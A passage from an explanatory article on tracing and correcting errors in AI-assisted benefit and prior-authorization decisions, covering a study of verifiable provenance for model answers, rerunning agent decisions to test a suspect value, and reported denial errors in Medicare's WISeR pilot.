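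Their figures also show that one error often occurs without the other. On the familiar documents, 60.0% of values and 85.2% of locations were right, so at least 25% of fields had a right location and a wrong value. These errors are the easiest for a reviewer to correct, because the correct value can be read at the marked place. On the foreign-agent registrations, 86.4% of values were right but only 69.9% of locations. At least 16% of fields there had a correct value with a link to the wrong place, so an auditor who trusted the link could reject a correct value.

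### What determined a model's answer

A saved prompt shows what a model received, but not which part of it led to the answer. If an agent reads an applicant's record, a reply from the wage register and some case notes, and then recommends denial, any of these could have been decisive. A rules engine's decision is easier to trace because the rule names the fields it uses.

The sentences a model names as its sources are often not enough to reproduce its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, using five sets of documents with 500 questions each. They asked models to name the sentences that supported an answer, then repeated the question with only those sentences as context. The new answer matched the original in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. On a set of legal contracts,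 the figures were 59%, 71% and 55%. Using the tenth of the text most similar to the question as context did no better on most of the sets.

Some of these failures may not be due to the citation. A model can change its answer between runs, and another model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. In a separate test, such judges were right about 94% of the time. The three models are also several generations old. Still, when a citation fails this test, a reviewer has to go back to the whole document.

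The researchers call evidence verifiable if the same model, given only that evidence, returns an equivalent answer, and minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer. Minimal evidence can be found by removing one sentence at a time and asking again, but on documents averaging 9,000 tokens this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their system, BLIP, searches for evidence at a cost comparable to that of the original question and always returns evidence that reproduces the answer.

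That guarantee applies to the answer the model gave, which may be wrong. If text recognition has already turned "Bi-weekly" into "weekly", BLIP will correctly identify the line that makes the model return "weekly". A reviewer can then compare that line with the image of the page, but finding the line is not evidence that the value is right. It also doesn't prove that the model relied on that line in the original run. For example, a pay stub may show the gross pay in two places, and either would be enough to produce the answer.

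A more direct test of a decision is to change the suspect value and run the step again, once for fixed rules and many times for an agent. Suppose an agent denies the application in 18 of 20 runs with "weekly" and in 3 of 20 with the corrected value. The wrong value then raised the chance of denial from about 15% to about 90%. If the agent denies it in 18 of 20 runs with either value, something else in the file was responsible, and correcting the field would not have helped the applicant.

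The rerun only works if everything else stays the same. The agency needs the original prompt, the rules in force at the time and the saved replies from every tool, since the wage register may have new entries by the time of the appeal. It also needs the same model. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the rerun only shows how a newer model treats the case. That may be enough for a fair new decision, but it does little to explain why the old one went wrong.

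### Correcting the record and deciding again

Once a caseworker has confirmed that the pay frequency is wrong, they should check the other fields behind the decision, in case another error was offsetting this one. The agency should then add the right value as a new version, with the caseworker's name, the date and the reason, and keep the old one. It then reruns every step that used the old value.

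The agency also has to apply the rules that were in force at the time of the application. If it raised the income limit in July, an application from April still falls under the April rules, so the lineage record has to include the version of the rules. The new result is an approval, and the agency owes the household the payments it has missed since the denial.

Correcting the agency's own record does not correct copies elsewhere. The denial may have closed the case in another program, triggered a letter, and been counted in the figures the agency reports. A forward query from the old decision finds these effects if the other programs also save what they received. Rerunning a case may also repeat its payment, so Lonkar requires that processing the same document twice with the same version never create a second payment. A corrected case has a new version, so the software must pay only the difference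 between the old and new amounts.

### Denials in Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people 65 or older or with a disability, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. Doctors in six states need advance approval for 13 services, such as spinal injections for pain. Private companies use AI to help review the medical records doctors submit. The programme's rules require a clinician to review every denial, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026).

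Some clinicians allege that the reasons they received for denials did not match their patients' charts. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports two examples. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona recalled a denial because the patient wasn't eligible for procedures in the middle of the back, when the patient needed an injection in the neck. Doctors and their staff suspect AI invented or garbled the information. The companies that review the requests say people make the final decisions. Jeremy Friese, who runs the company that reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such AI errors.

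Staff at Victory Wound Care describe a similar case in HMP Global Learning Network's *The Human Cost of Automated Denials*. A reviewing company refused their request for a skin graft on a patient's foot, writing that their notes showed a plan to use wound products for more than 12 weeks. The staff say the notes contained no such plan.

If these accounts are accurate, several faults could explain each denial. In Webb's case, the software may have extracted "numbness" from a sentence that ruled it out, or it may have extracted the value correctly and then applied a rule backwards. A human reviewer may also have misread the chart or picked the wrong reason from a list. A lineage record would make it possible to tell these faults apart. If the raw text is "no numbness" and the stored value is "present", the extraction failed. If the stored value is "absent", the fault came later, and the record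 of rules and reviewer actions would show where.

The public does not have such records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, seeking, among other things, any tests of the companies' software for accuracy or invented information. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more. EFF's list of the released documents includes contracts, status reports, complaints from doctors, a guide to quality measures and the applications of 66 companies. None of the listed items is a case-by-case record of what the software read in a chart. The companies may keep such records, but EFF says little is known about how their systems work.

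The public documents support several explanations for the denials. EFF (2026) reports that two of the companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Extraction errors could have contributed, but so could strict rules, requests that did not qualify, or the companies' pay, which is a share of the money Medicare saves. They lose that pay when a patient wins on appeal. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Those decisions would have no extracted field to trace.

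Even the denial letter, the final record of a decision, was sometimes missing. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March 2026 about complaints of blank or incomplete decision letters, and cited "denial patterns that raise questions". In February, CMS had written to the Arizona contractor after learning that it had sent no decision letters. The company replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, includes a survey of 16 hospitals in which respondents reported that denials often lacked clear reasons and did not fit the clinical criteria. The survey does not identify the cause.

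In one case, the clinicians' account identifies the fault. The Victory patient's foot healed, and the team treated a wound on the arm instead. Arm wounds need no advance approval under the programme, so the staff left the approval number blank, as a Medicare representative had told them to. Medicare's claims system still rejected the claim because the number was missing. If this account is right, the error was in the rule that processed the correctly blank field, and a better extraction model would not have prevented the rejection.

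The team could seek a correction only through the ordinary appeals process. It lost the first appeal and expected to wait until late in the year for a hearing before a judge. Another patient, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington state, was denied on 4 March and approved on 30 March after his doctor appealed. The reversal doesn't show whether the first decision rested on a misread chart, a misapplied rule or a reviewer's judgment. Members of Congress have asked CMS how many denials the companies overturned after doctors requested a review, according to Healthcare Dive, but that count wouldn't show the reasons for the denials either. An appeal also corrects only one case. If one version of a company's software misread "no numbness" in Webb's chart, it may have made the same mistake with other patients, and only someone with the company's records could find them.
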